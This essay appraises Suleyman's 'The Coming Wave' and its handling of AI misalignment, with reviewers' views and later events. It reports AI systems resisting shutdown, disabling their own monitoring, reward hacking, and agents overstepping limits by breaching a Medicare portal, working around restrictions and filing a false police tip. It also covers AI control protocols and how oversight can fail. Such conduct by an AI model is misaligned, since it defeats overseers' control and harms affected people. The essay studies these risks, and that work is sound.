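The contents page of *The Coming Wave* shows roughly how much space the book gives to autonomy and technical safety. Autonomy is one of the four features, which share a 14-page chapter, and technical safety is one of the ten steps, which share 42 pages. If the features and steps each get equal space within those pages, autonomy takes three and a half pages and technical safety about four. Together that is less than 3% of the 284 pages of main text in the American paperback, and the safety step covers biology as well as AI.

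*The Coming Wave* has no chapter on alignment, but it has an 11-page chapter on robots, quantum computing and energy. The glossary has 13 entries, including "waves" and "technology", but none for alignment or superintelligence. It does define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people.

The page count is a crude measure. The features may not have equal shares, and Suleyman returns to the subject in other chapters. Some pages that never mention misaligned AI discuss audits and choke points, which would also help against it. The count excludes the paperback's afterword and notes, but even if all eight pages of the afterword were about misalignment, the total would still be below 6%. The count also doesn't measure how well the book explains the danger.

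### What Suleyman wrote

The passages are short but alarming. Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, a long set of extracts on a Slovenian website, includes several from the chapter on the four features. Suleyman writes that asymmetry and omni-use are to some extent features of all technology, but autonomy is not. He says people won't always be able to predict what autonomous systems do next. If AGI arrives, he writes, it will bring containment problems "beyond anything else we've ever encountered", and humans may no longer be at the top of the food chain. Mitcham and Fuchs also quote him on AI systems "conducting their own R&D cycles", a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

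An earlier chapter helps explain why he goes no further. Suleyman complains there that technology's elites became absorbed by the idea of an "intelligence explosion", and he wants the debate to focus on what AI will be able to do soon. He proposes the term "artificial capable intelligence" for a stage before superintelligence, when AI can achieve complex goals with minimal oversight. That stage is a sensible subject for a book, but misalignment is still relevant to it, because a system that pursues complex goals with minimal oversight can already pursue the wrong ones.

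Suleyman discusses alignment directly in the chapter on the dilemma. He argues that solving it once isn't enough, because developers have to solve it again for every sufficiently powerful AI, wherever anyone builds one. This is one of the book's best points, and it gives a reason for wanting containment as well as alignment.

Suleyman is less convincing when he writes, in a related passage quoted by a LibraryThing reader, that even an AI "fully aligned with human interests" might overwrite its programming and discard its safety features. It might do so by mistake, but an AI whose goals really matched people's would have good reason to keep those features. The warning makes more sense for a system that only appears to be aligned.

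In the step on technical safety, Suleyman calls for a "bulletproof off switch" and admits that nobody knows how to build one for technologies that "might actively resist". The same reader's extracts mention a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to give AI systems "built-in systematic doubt". Such an AI would be unsure what people want and would treat their behaviour as evidence. If somebody reached for the off switch, it should infer that it was probably about to do something they wouldn't like and let them press it, whereas an AI certain of its goal would not have that reason to allow it. Suleyman also asks how developers could give a powerful AI secure values, and how it might infer those values from people.

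Suleyman's strictest rule appears in the step on culture, where he calls recursive self-improvement and autonomy "boundaries we should not cross". A reviewer on the forum LessWrong complained that he gives this advice only one sentence. It needed much more explanation, because companies now use AI to help develop their next models and sell AI agents that work for long periods without supervision. A reader can't tell whether Suleyman would have forbidden all of this or only some extreme version.

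In the first chapter, Suleyman writes that when technology harms society, the failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" but depends on its context, how people govern it and what they use it for. That is a reasonable account of explosives or the phonograph, but not of an AI system that learned the wrong goal in training, because the fault would be in the system whoever owned it. He comes closer to this problem in the chapter excerpt published by Rowe, where he discusses "revenge effects", cases in which a technology defeats its own purpose, as when overuse of antibiotics makes them less effective. He could have extended this idea to AI systems that defeat the purpose of their instructions.

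### Four problems he could have explained

By 2023, researchers could explain fairly plainly why an AI might act against its makers' wishes even if nobody meant harm. Suleyman's former company, DeepMind, had done some of this work while he was there.

The simplest problem is that a system can meet a goal as literally stated without doing what its designers intended. In 2017, DeepMind researchers tried to train a simulated robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm earned the reward by turning the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) collected this and dozens of similar cases in DeepMind's *Specification gaming*.

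Advanced language models do the same in more realistic work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that when OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a program run faster, it found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. Developers have since reduced such cheating in some models far more than in others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 test scenarios, gives rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

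Developers can also state a goal correctly and still train a system that learns a different one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to play a game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran past it to the end of the level. The AI was still skilful, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Its behaviour in training didn't reveal this, because both goals led it to the same place.

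Researchers still can't reliably predict what a system will learn from its training. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice and said AI should enslave humans. Good behaviour can also spread from one setting to another. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Anthropic models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and this cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly".

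The third problem is that many different goals give a system the same reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. In a toy calculation, a system can end up in one of four situations, one of which is being switched off, and its goal is equally likely to favour any of them. Three in four goals then give it a reason to stay on. With a hundred situations, 99 in 100 do. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their theorems describe ideal planners, and training doesn't pick goals at random, so the arithmetic doesn't give the odds for a real system.

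Experiments have since produced some of the behaviour, though its cause is disputed. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of runs under certain conditions. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, so the models may have been putting the task ahead of the warning, with no general wish to survive. Either way, an off switch is not bulletproof if a system will disable it to finish its work. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence,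 but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The last problem is supervision. In OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind, people watched pairs of short clips and chose the better behaviour, and the AI learned from their choices. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Later versions of this method became a standard way to train chatbots, and Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection used one heavily on Pi.

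People can catch out a robot hand by moving the camera, but it is much harder to catch out a system that understands the work better than they do. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the spring before the book came out, says that current methods rely on human supervision, but people "won't be able to reliably supervise" superhuman models.

Researchers hope to use weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) estimated how often this would work when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The supervisor's estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate, but only 10% for finding a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code. Training can also teach a system to please its grader at the expense of its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking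 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

### Why Suleyman stressed misuse

Suleyman explained his emphasis on misuse in an 80,000 Hours interview published on 1 September 2023. For years he had tried to get sceptics to take the dangers of AI seriously, and "the obsession with superintelligence" had not helped. Officials who heard about recursive self-improvement thought it was speculative and decided the subject wasn't for them. People who had barely heard of AGI knew about paperclips, from a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. He said national security officials were "much more sober" and already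 thought in terms of hostile groups and threats to the state, so the way to reach them was to talk about misuse. He had tried to frame the book in the same way.

Suleyman had sat through many such meetings, so his account deserves some weight, but it mostly describes the years before the book. When Wiblin suggested that superintelligence no longer sounded so crazy, Suleyman agreed. He said such talk had been premature even in 2020, but that persuading people was now "kind of easy" because anyone could try a chatbot and imagine something ten or a hundred times better.

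Other evidence from that month suggests that officials were already paying attention to talk of superintelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, warned that such talk had "begun to shape policy action", and pointed to Britain's decision to centre its coming summit on safety. It called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and urged leaders to concentrate on more certain problems. Its warning supports Suleyman's view that the subject can be a distraction, but not his claim that it drives officials away.

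His more substantive reason, he told Wiblin, was that he did not expect a model to deceive its makers and get "out of the box" just because they had made it more capable. He thought this way of talking treated software too much like a person. He added that larger models had turned out to be easier to align. People once said language models would always be racist and toxic, he said, but developers could now get "extremely nuanced and precise behaviours" from them.

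If he was right about this, it would be a better reason for a short treatment than any argument about tactics. But his evidence comes from cases where supervision is easy, since anyone can check whether a chatbot is being racist by reading its replies. It can't show that alignment will improve where people can't judge the work. At the end of the interview he played down even this reason, saying he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly". He called misalignment "a super critical issue" and wanted ten times as many people to work on it.

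What Suleyman said in other interviews that September varied with the audience. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) presented containment as a way to stop AI slipping free of human control. He told Marketplace, in *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), that designing an AI to improve itself meant "taking a human out of the loop". Yet Fortune (2023) quoted him as calling "the existential-risk stuff" a "completely bonkers distraction" from practical issues such as privacy and bias. The forum post *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI* points out that he had also signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. "Bonkers" is a strange word to use after signing that statement, though someone can believe both that a danger is real and that people talk about it too much.

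Suleyman writes too briefly about AI that acts against human wishes for a book of nearly 300 pages about keeping control of technology, though starting with misuse makes sense in a half-hour meeting with a minister. He calls for an Apollo programme on safety as his first step, and readers who are going to pay for one need to know what problem the researchers would be trying to solve. He could have shown them with the brick and coin examples, which don't require any mention of superintelligence and are less speculative than much of what he did include.

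The book's scope is a better defence. Suleyman was writing about both AI and synthetic biology, and he needed a central idea that applied to both. Containment does, but alignment doesn't, because a strand of DNA has no goals. He still had room for a chapter on alignment, or at least half of one.

### Whether containment could work without alignment

After *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) wrote in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* that AI had "crossed an inflection point" on the way to superintelligence, and that the real question was whether people could shape it to help humanity flourish. In a later post, reported in *Microsoft AI CEO*, he accused the industry of confusing containment with alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote. He thinks alignment amounts to "asking nicely" unless containment comes first.

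For AI systems that their operators can still outmatch, Suleyman is probably right that containment doesn't need alignment. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and colleagues (2023) developed safeguards that assume a model might be trying to cheat. They had a strong model write code in which it might hide a flaw. A weaker, trusted model checked the code, and people examined a small share of it. These methods caught far more of the flaws than simple checks did, without requiring the strong model to be trustworthy. Putting containment first, as Suleyman recommends, also makes sense for research, since people who study misaligned systems need somewhere safe to keep them.

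Containment becomes harder as the system becomes more capable. Suleyman's history of laboratory accidents gives some idea of the difficulty. In the extracts on LibraryThing, he notes that the SARS virus escaped four times from the same laboratory in Beijing. In another case, a leaking pipe at Britain's Pirbright Institute caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that cost £147 million. A capable AI system could be harder to contain than a virus because it could search for such weaknesses.

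There is also a theoretical limit, because no test can determine for every possible program, including AI, whether running it would ever harm people. If such a test existed, someone could take any harmless program, add a harmful instruction at the end, and use the test to find out whether the original program would ever finish, since the harm would happen only if it did. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer that question for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, or unplug a computer.

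Containing these systems is difficult in practice because people want to use them. A superintelligent AI on a sealed computer that nobody consults might be well contained, but it would produce none of the medicines or clean energy that Suleyman hopes for. Once people act on its advice, it affects the world outside the computer, and they face the supervision problem again because they have to judge whether the advice is good. Licences, audits and chip controls can limit who builds such a system, but a licensed company would still have to work out how to build one that does what people want.

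Suleyman argues in the book that one company's success at alignment doesn't make a careless rival's system safe, so alignment needs containment as well. Ryan Greenblatt, the lead researcher on *AI Control*, has put the existential risk from misalignment at 7% if governments are willing to coordinate internationally and safety work is heavily funded, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. That coordination is close to Suleyman's containment, and much of the safety work would be alignment research.

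## What AI safety researchers made of it

Stuart Russell, whose proposal for "built-in systematic doubt" Suleyman includes in the book, has worked for years on how people could keep control of AI systems cleverer than themselves. On the book's website, he calls The Coming Wave "a practical and optimistic road map for action" on that problem, which he considers the most important of our time.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who works on preventing engineered pandemics, calls the book "strikingly lucid and refreshingly balanced" and writes that "with every page turned, our odds improve." He describes Suleyman's dilemma as having to steer between "accessible catastrophe" and "omnipresent surveillance".

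Esvelt's praise is useful because he knows biology far better than Gregory or Worley, who both found the book's treatment of it thin. But he was writing a few lines of publicity and didn't say whether the biology was detailed enough. Russell wrote a single sentence, and described the book's subject in the terms of his own research. Suleyman's idea of containment is broader, since it also covers DNA printers, which aren't expected to seize power. Still, Russell would hardly have recommended the book if it ignored AI that escapes human control, so his praise counts against the claim that it does. It doesn't count against the complaint that Suleyman explains this risk too briefly.

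### Two reviews from September 2023

Few alignment researchers seem to have reviewed the book. The two published assessments easiest to find are by a newsletter writer and an investor, who both follow AI risk closely.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly digest of AI news, commented on the book in early September 2023, when he had seen notes on it but hadn't read it. He thought Suleyman was writing for people who don't follow AI, and that Suleyman "conspicuously does not discuss extinction risks". This is incorrect, since Suleyman does mention "an existential risk to the species", but it is closer to the truth as a comment on the book's emphasis. Mowshowitz had a higher opinion of Suleyman's 80,000 Hours interview. He thought Suleyman had engaged properly with the questions and that much of his thinking was very good.

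In the same newsletter, though not about the book, Mowshowitz discussed a question close to Suleyman's narrow path. If a technology is dangerous enough, governments can control who has it or police what everyone does with it. For advanced AI, he expected that controlling access would restrict freedom less. A reader raised a version of Suleyman's containment problem, replying that such controls might work for a few years at most, because engineers who know that something is possible tend to work out how to do it, and there are many small private data centres. Mowshowitz also stressed that his comparison assumed somebody had already solved alignment. Otherwise, he thought, letting such systems spread would kill everyone.

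Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor, reviewed the book on 28 September. He gave it four stars, mainly because a reputable insider had made a serious attempt to convince ordinary readers that big changes were close. McCluskey had tried something similar the year before, when he mostly failed to persuade superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, that AI would transform the world within a decade or so. He guessed that about 2% of Suleyman's readers would change their minds.

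McCluskey wanted a graph showing how AI systems had become more general. By 2023, developers were spending much of their effort suppressing abilities they didn't want, whereas a decade earlier it was hard to see how a program built to play Go could be any good at chess. He also found Suleyman vague about what failure would look like, and could only guess what "containment" meant.

His objections to the ten steps, in the version of the review on LessWrong, are more technical than those of the policy journals:

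- **The Apollo programme** might suit research where people roughly agree on what they want, such as working out what happens inside a model. But nobody agrees on how to give an AI its goals, and one big project could crowd out unfashionable approaches that might be safer.
- **Limits on copying a model's weights**, the numbers that make up a trained system, would also have to stop the AI from copying them itself. McCluskey didn't see how to ensure that.
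- **Openness about failures**, on the model of aviation, works only if failures become serious gradually.

The first point improves on Mitcham and Fuchs's criticism of the Apollo comparison because it gives a government something to do, namely to spend an Apollo-sized budget on many rival teams. The third is the most important, since Suleyman argues that a single failure could be catastrophic.

McCluskey concluded that the advice was "vaguely good, but likely too ordinary" for the size of the problem. He noticed that Suleyman emphasized the risks more in podcasts than in the book, and suspected that the publicity might do more good than the text.

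### Rob Wiblin's questions about timing

The most searching podcast questions came from 80,000 Hours listeners, and Wiblin put them to Suleyman. One was about Suleyman's Modern Turing Test, which gives an AI system $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million. He had said that AI might pass within two years, but that developers probably wouldn't need to slow down for about ten. Wiblin found these forecasts hard to reconcile because running a profitable business involves so many different activities.

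Suleyman said he had meant a business with minor human oversight. A person would register the company and manage the bank account, while the AI came up with a product, negotiated with a manufacturer and found someone to ship the goods. He then returned to his distinction between misuse and autonomy, and said he saw no evidence that such a system would get out of control on its own.

That distinction is a real answer, but the point about oversight is much weaker, because somebody who fills in the company's registration forms isn't checking what the AI tells the manufacturer. Suleyman left the months of planning and bargaining for profit to the AI, and that is when it would have the most chance to lie or cut corners.

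In a passage of the book that McCluskey quotes, Suleyman expects AI to pass the test with a few human interventions within a year, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years", which would be between 2026 and 2028. In the week of publication he also told Marketplace that developers might match human intelligence within three years. Dangerous autonomy, however, would not arrive until 2031 even if it took eight years instead of ten. He therefore expected several years in which AI could be as clever as people and run companies alone without being a serious danger in itself.

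That is possible if the danger depends on something besides ability. Suleyman named two capabilities that would make him expect the danger sooner. One is autonomy by design, in which developers build a system to set its own goals, learn to use any tool and make decisions without human oversight. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which they build it to rewrite its own code and retrain itself on new data. He said Inflection was working on neither. He agreed with Wiblin that training a much larger chatbot would not be dangerous as long as it lacked these capabilities.

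Wiblin objected that plenty of people were already trying to build agents that needed less and less supervision, and asked what would stop them from producing useful ones for ten years. Suleyman replied, a little confusingly, that he didn't think there would be useful examples. He added that work on such abilities need not be an existential threat itself, but would be a first step towards a greater threat.

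He didn't claim that the ten-year figure was very precise. He recalled a 2011 conference in Oxford where people passed round a sheet of paper to write down when they expected human-level AI. The answers varied hugely, and he thought people were still very bad at such estimates. He also didn't mean the figure to be reassuring. He gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within the decade, and said this was already a serious risk.

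### The intelligence explosion

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Suleyman had dismissed the main argument for worrying sooner, the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The commenter wrote that nobody had ever produced a solid rebuttal of it, and that people mostly rejected it because it sounded like science fiction. Nothing in principle prevents an AI from improving itself, the commenter argued, and somebody will probably build one that can eventually, because the ability would help with almost any task.

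People call this an explosion because each improvement could speed up the next. Suppose AI systems take a year to double their own ability, and each doubling makes them better researchers, so the next takes 20% less time. The doublings then take 1 year, 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into five years. Real systems would run into limits on chips and electricity long before that, but they might become far more capable than people first. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy discoveries come first, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

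The argument therefore depends on whether AI systems get better at AI research faster than the research gets harder. The commenter was right that Suleyman didn't answer this. He said only that he saw no evidence of a runaway process, which was true in 2023 but not very informative, since hardly any AI system could yet do AI research. But the commenter's argument shows only that self-improvement is possible and useful, not that the doublings would speed up or when they would begin. Suleyman also treated self-improvement as a warning sign, so he hadn't dismissed it entirely.

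### How the estimate has held up

It is too early to judge the estimate, because ten years from the interview is 2033. The two warning signs are easier to check, and by December 2026 developers had made substantial progress towards both.

Companies now build agents to choose their own tools and work alone for long periods. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for its strongest public model. If Suleyman meant that useful agents were ten years away, he was badly wrong. But these agents still work on tasks that people give them and choose only the intermediate goals, so they fall short of the strong form of autonomy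 he described.

AI also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. Each generation of systems already helps to build the next, though this still falls short of a model retraining itself without human help. But according to *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, Suleyman was still waiting in December 2025 for agents to pass his business test, and expected them to do so within about two years.

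Agents have also begun to do things their developers did not want. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October 2026. One of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age (November 2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

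*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described similar behaviour by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, October 2026).

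In 2023 Suleyman told Wiblin that it was misguided anthropomorphism to imagine a model getting "out of the box". Both companies have since disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. In most of the cases Anthropic described, persistence with a task was enough to cause this, without any humanlike longing for freedom. Suleyman was right to distrust comparing models to humans, but wrong to expect good behaviour on that basis. His view that a chatbot without tools is much less dangerous than an agent has held up better.

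McCluskey thought a culture of openness would need failures mild enough to learn from. These failures have been mild enough, but the learning has been slow. The Australian government did not hear about the June breach until September, and Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip.

Gray Swan tested models for cheating, which is easier to measure than escape. The most capable models cheated relatively rarely. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 4.1% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least. This gives some support to Suleyman's claim that more capable models are easier to align, although their developers may have worked harder on the problem.

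The rates may also rise when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat.

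None of this amounts to the mass harm that Suleyman said was about a decade away. Nobody has reported a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, and an agent that cheats on a coding task may be far from able to cause one. But he had told Wiblin that autonomy and self-improvement would probably bring the danger sooner. Both have advanced quickly, so by his own reasoning his 2023 estimate now looks too long.

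### From personal AI to superintelligence

Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection was "not an AGI company" and was not trying to build a superintelligence. That year he also discussed superintelligence with the podcaster Sam Harris as "a distraction from more pressing problems", according to the episode's introduction, as transcribed on Podchaser. In November 2025 he announced that he would lead a team at Microsoft to build a superintelligence. Until then, a contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now "free to pursue" its own superintelligence.

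In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He wanted systems that concentrate on particular fields, with "real restrictions on autonomy", and that keep humanity "at the top of the food chain", an image he had also used in the book. He was much blunter about the danger than he had been in 2023. He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe. Developers would have to contain and align such a system constantly, because it would keep improving.

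Some safety researchers agree. In June, Reed (2026) interviewed one whose new non-profit, Resolution, supports neglected lines of research. The researcher thought that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected a crucial change as models surpassed human intelligence.

Suleyman hopes that specialised systems will be easier to control. His best example is a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. Doctors can check its answers against the patient's eventual diagnosis, which makes it easier to supervise. But the system is an orchestrator, a program that directs other AI models, and it got its best results with a general-purpose model from OpenAI. A system with expert knowledge of medicine would also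 have other uses, if the book's omni-use argument is right. And the first product he lists in the essay, a companion that helps everyone to learn, work and feel supported, isn't specialised.

He also promises that humanist superintelligence will serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". This is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody knows how to guarantee safety. If the research is unfinished, limiting a system's field and autonomy may reduce the risk but can't ensure that it always does what people want.

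### Containment before alignment

In the book, Suleyman used "containment" to mean society's control over a technology and its spread. In the 2025 essay he uses it more narrowly, to mean securing and controlling a particular AI system, while alignment means making the system "care" enough about people not to harm them. This narrower meaning brings him closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

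In a Bloomberg interview that TelecomTalk dates to 12 December 2025, Suleyman called containment and alignment "red lines" that Microsoft would have to satisfy before it released superintelligent tools. He promised that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us". LatestLY reported on 11 January 2026 that he was urging companies to put containment ahead of full alignment. The two positions are compatible, since a company can require both before release and still need to achieve containment first.

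The promise to stop is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it might forbid any superintelligence, because Suleyman himself says nobody can rule out that one would escape control. If it applies only when Microsoft's managers judge the risk too high, it depends entirely on their judgment. He had similarly promised Wiblin that he would step back from autonomy and self-improvement when it became necessary, again without giving a threshold. The promise also constrained Microsoft little when he made it, because he had just told Axios that his team was "a good year or two" from producing frontier models (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025).

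A Semafor journalist thought Suleyman's concern about safety was genuine because he had talked about it long before ChatGPT (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). That seems right, but outsiders can't check even a sincere promise if it comes without a test.

### Model welfare

Suleyman's main quarrel with another developer in 2026 was over model welfare, the idea that AI systems might have interests people should respect. In June he told Nilay Patel that it was dangerous to call AI "alive", according to a summary of Patel's *Mustafa Suleyman discusses AI superintelligence*. He made the case at length on 16 September in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). Holmes noted in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* that Anthropic's call to slow down AI development was dominating the news at the time and had drawn similar calls from leaders at OpenAI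 and Microsoft.

Suleyman objects to the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, a long statement of the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It says Anthropic is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter morally. Anthropic uses the document in training, so Suleyman reasons that Claude learns it may be conscious and may deserve rights. He argues that a system trained this way would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that controlling it "may well be impossible" once it became more capable than people.

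He also insists that AI systems are not conscious and are "internally hollow", but his argument about control doesn't depend on this. A system with no feelings could still resist its operators if training had taught it to behave as if it had rights, and a conscious one might cooperate fully.

There is good evidence that training documents affect how a model behaves, which supports part of his reasoning. But some of it favours Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older models on documents about Claude's constitution, and this reduced the models' misbehaviour. The experiment didn't test the passages about welfare separately, so they might still do harm that the rest of the document outweighs. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the passages and one without, and comparing how each responds to correction or shutdown.

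Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Axios, *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, November 2026). Suleyman was not satisfied, and said Microsoft would not adopt comparable protections and that he would oppose them for as long as he kept his job (EconoTimes, *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, 1 December 2026).

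The dispute has changed Suleyman's view considerably since he spoke to Wiblin in 2023. He thought then that the idea of a model deceiving its makers and escaping was a distraction, and that the danger would come from abilities developers deliberately added. He now warns that a well-intentioned developer could accidentally train an AI to resist control, which is a more specific theory of misalignment than any he gave in the book.

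## Alarm, optimism and the author's commercial interest

Suleyman warned about AI in *The Coming Wave* while running an AI company and expecting the technology to do a great deal of good. This invites three complaints: that the book contradicts itself, that nothing in his argument supports his hope of containment, and that he profits from what he warns against.

Suleyman does profit from it, but that can't settle the other two complaints. Whether two statements contradict each other, or an argument supports a hope, doesn't depend on the author's finances. His interest matters where readers have to take his word for something. They have to do so less in the book, where they can look up the price of a DNA synthesiser, than in interviews about his own company, where he assured listeners that its training runs were not dangerous.

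It's also unclear whether his commercial interest would favour alarm or optimism. Alarm can be good for business, because a dangerous product sounds powerful and because large companies can afford licences and audits more easily than small ones. Optimism reassures customers. A critic could find self-interest in a gloomy book, a cheerful one or a mixture, so the charge explains very little about the book Suleyman wrote.

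### Whether the book contradicts itself

Suleyman anticipated the complaint that he contradicts himself. In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote in their Issues in Science and Technology review, he writes that a contradictory view of technology is "the most honest assessment of where we are". He is right about what technology does. The same machine can print DNA for a vaccine or for a pathogen, so it is reasonable to expect both.

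Suleyman is less consistent about his own temperament, though his argument doesn't depend on it. In the first chapter he calls himself "by default, an optimist" and remembers how installing the Netscape browser captivated him as a teenager. But he told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist and that the framing was "BS".

The more serious tension is practical, because an honest account of mixed effects gives no guidance on what to do. Suleyman wants to slow the technology down, but in the dilemma he and Bhaskar define, disaster might follow from new technologies or from "even their absence".

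### Whether to build quickly or slowly

If Suleyman is right that stagnant societies tend to collapse and that the world needs AI's help, a permanent ban would be a mistake. But that is no reason to hurry, and he too readily assumes that the danger of stopping also applies to slowing down. A country that delayed its most advanced AI systems by five years while continuing the rest of its science would not be stagnant in the way his historical examples were.

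Delay can lead to deaths, which is a real argument for speed. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's delay in AI-designed medicine leads to ten million deaths, and that the disaster to avoid is a pathogen that kills a billion people. A year's delay then saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point. Suleyman does not estimate the harm from delay or the reduction in risk. The reduction would depend on how people used the year. It might easily exceed one percentage point if researchers learned to make the systems safer and governments learned to inspect them, but waiting alone would not reduce the risk.

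Some of Suleyman's arguments favour going slowly. He thinks the chances of staying on the narrow path shrink as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more widespread, and faster progress makes that happen sooner. Most of the benefits can also still come later, whereas nobody can reverse a pandemic. But a company that slows down alone may just give the lead to a more careless rival.

Together, Suleyman's claims support a slower pace that the main developers agree on. They don't establish what a single developer should do without an agreement, and the danger of stagnation doesn't show that the world needed Inflection to build one of the largest supercomputers.

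### Hope and pessimism aversion

The complaint about unsupported hope is stronger. Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book argues that containment is not possible, and they found those arguments compelling. Suleyman ends his first chapter by writing that containment must be possible "for all our sakes", but there he expresses how badly people need it without giving evidence that it can be achieved. His ten steps would be better evidence if he had shown how they could overcome the rivalry and profit motive that he earlier describes as nearly irresistible. Several of the steps require the states and companies driven by these incentives to act against them.

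Mitcham and Fuchs doubted that anyone could enforce global rules on AI, and suggested that Suleyman might himself have the pessimism aversion he diagnoses. They thought his epilogue, in which he imagines technology making people happier and healthier, sounded like "the kind of bland cliché that ChatGPT would write".

The diagnosis doesn't quite fit the book, since Suleyman spends most of it insisting that seriously destabilising outcomes are possible. He does refuse to accept that nothing will work. His hope is poorly supported as a prediction, which would be a fault in a forecaster. But it is a good reason to try, because people reasonably attempt a plan that will probably fail when they have no better one, and he admits that nobody has a plan sure to succeed.

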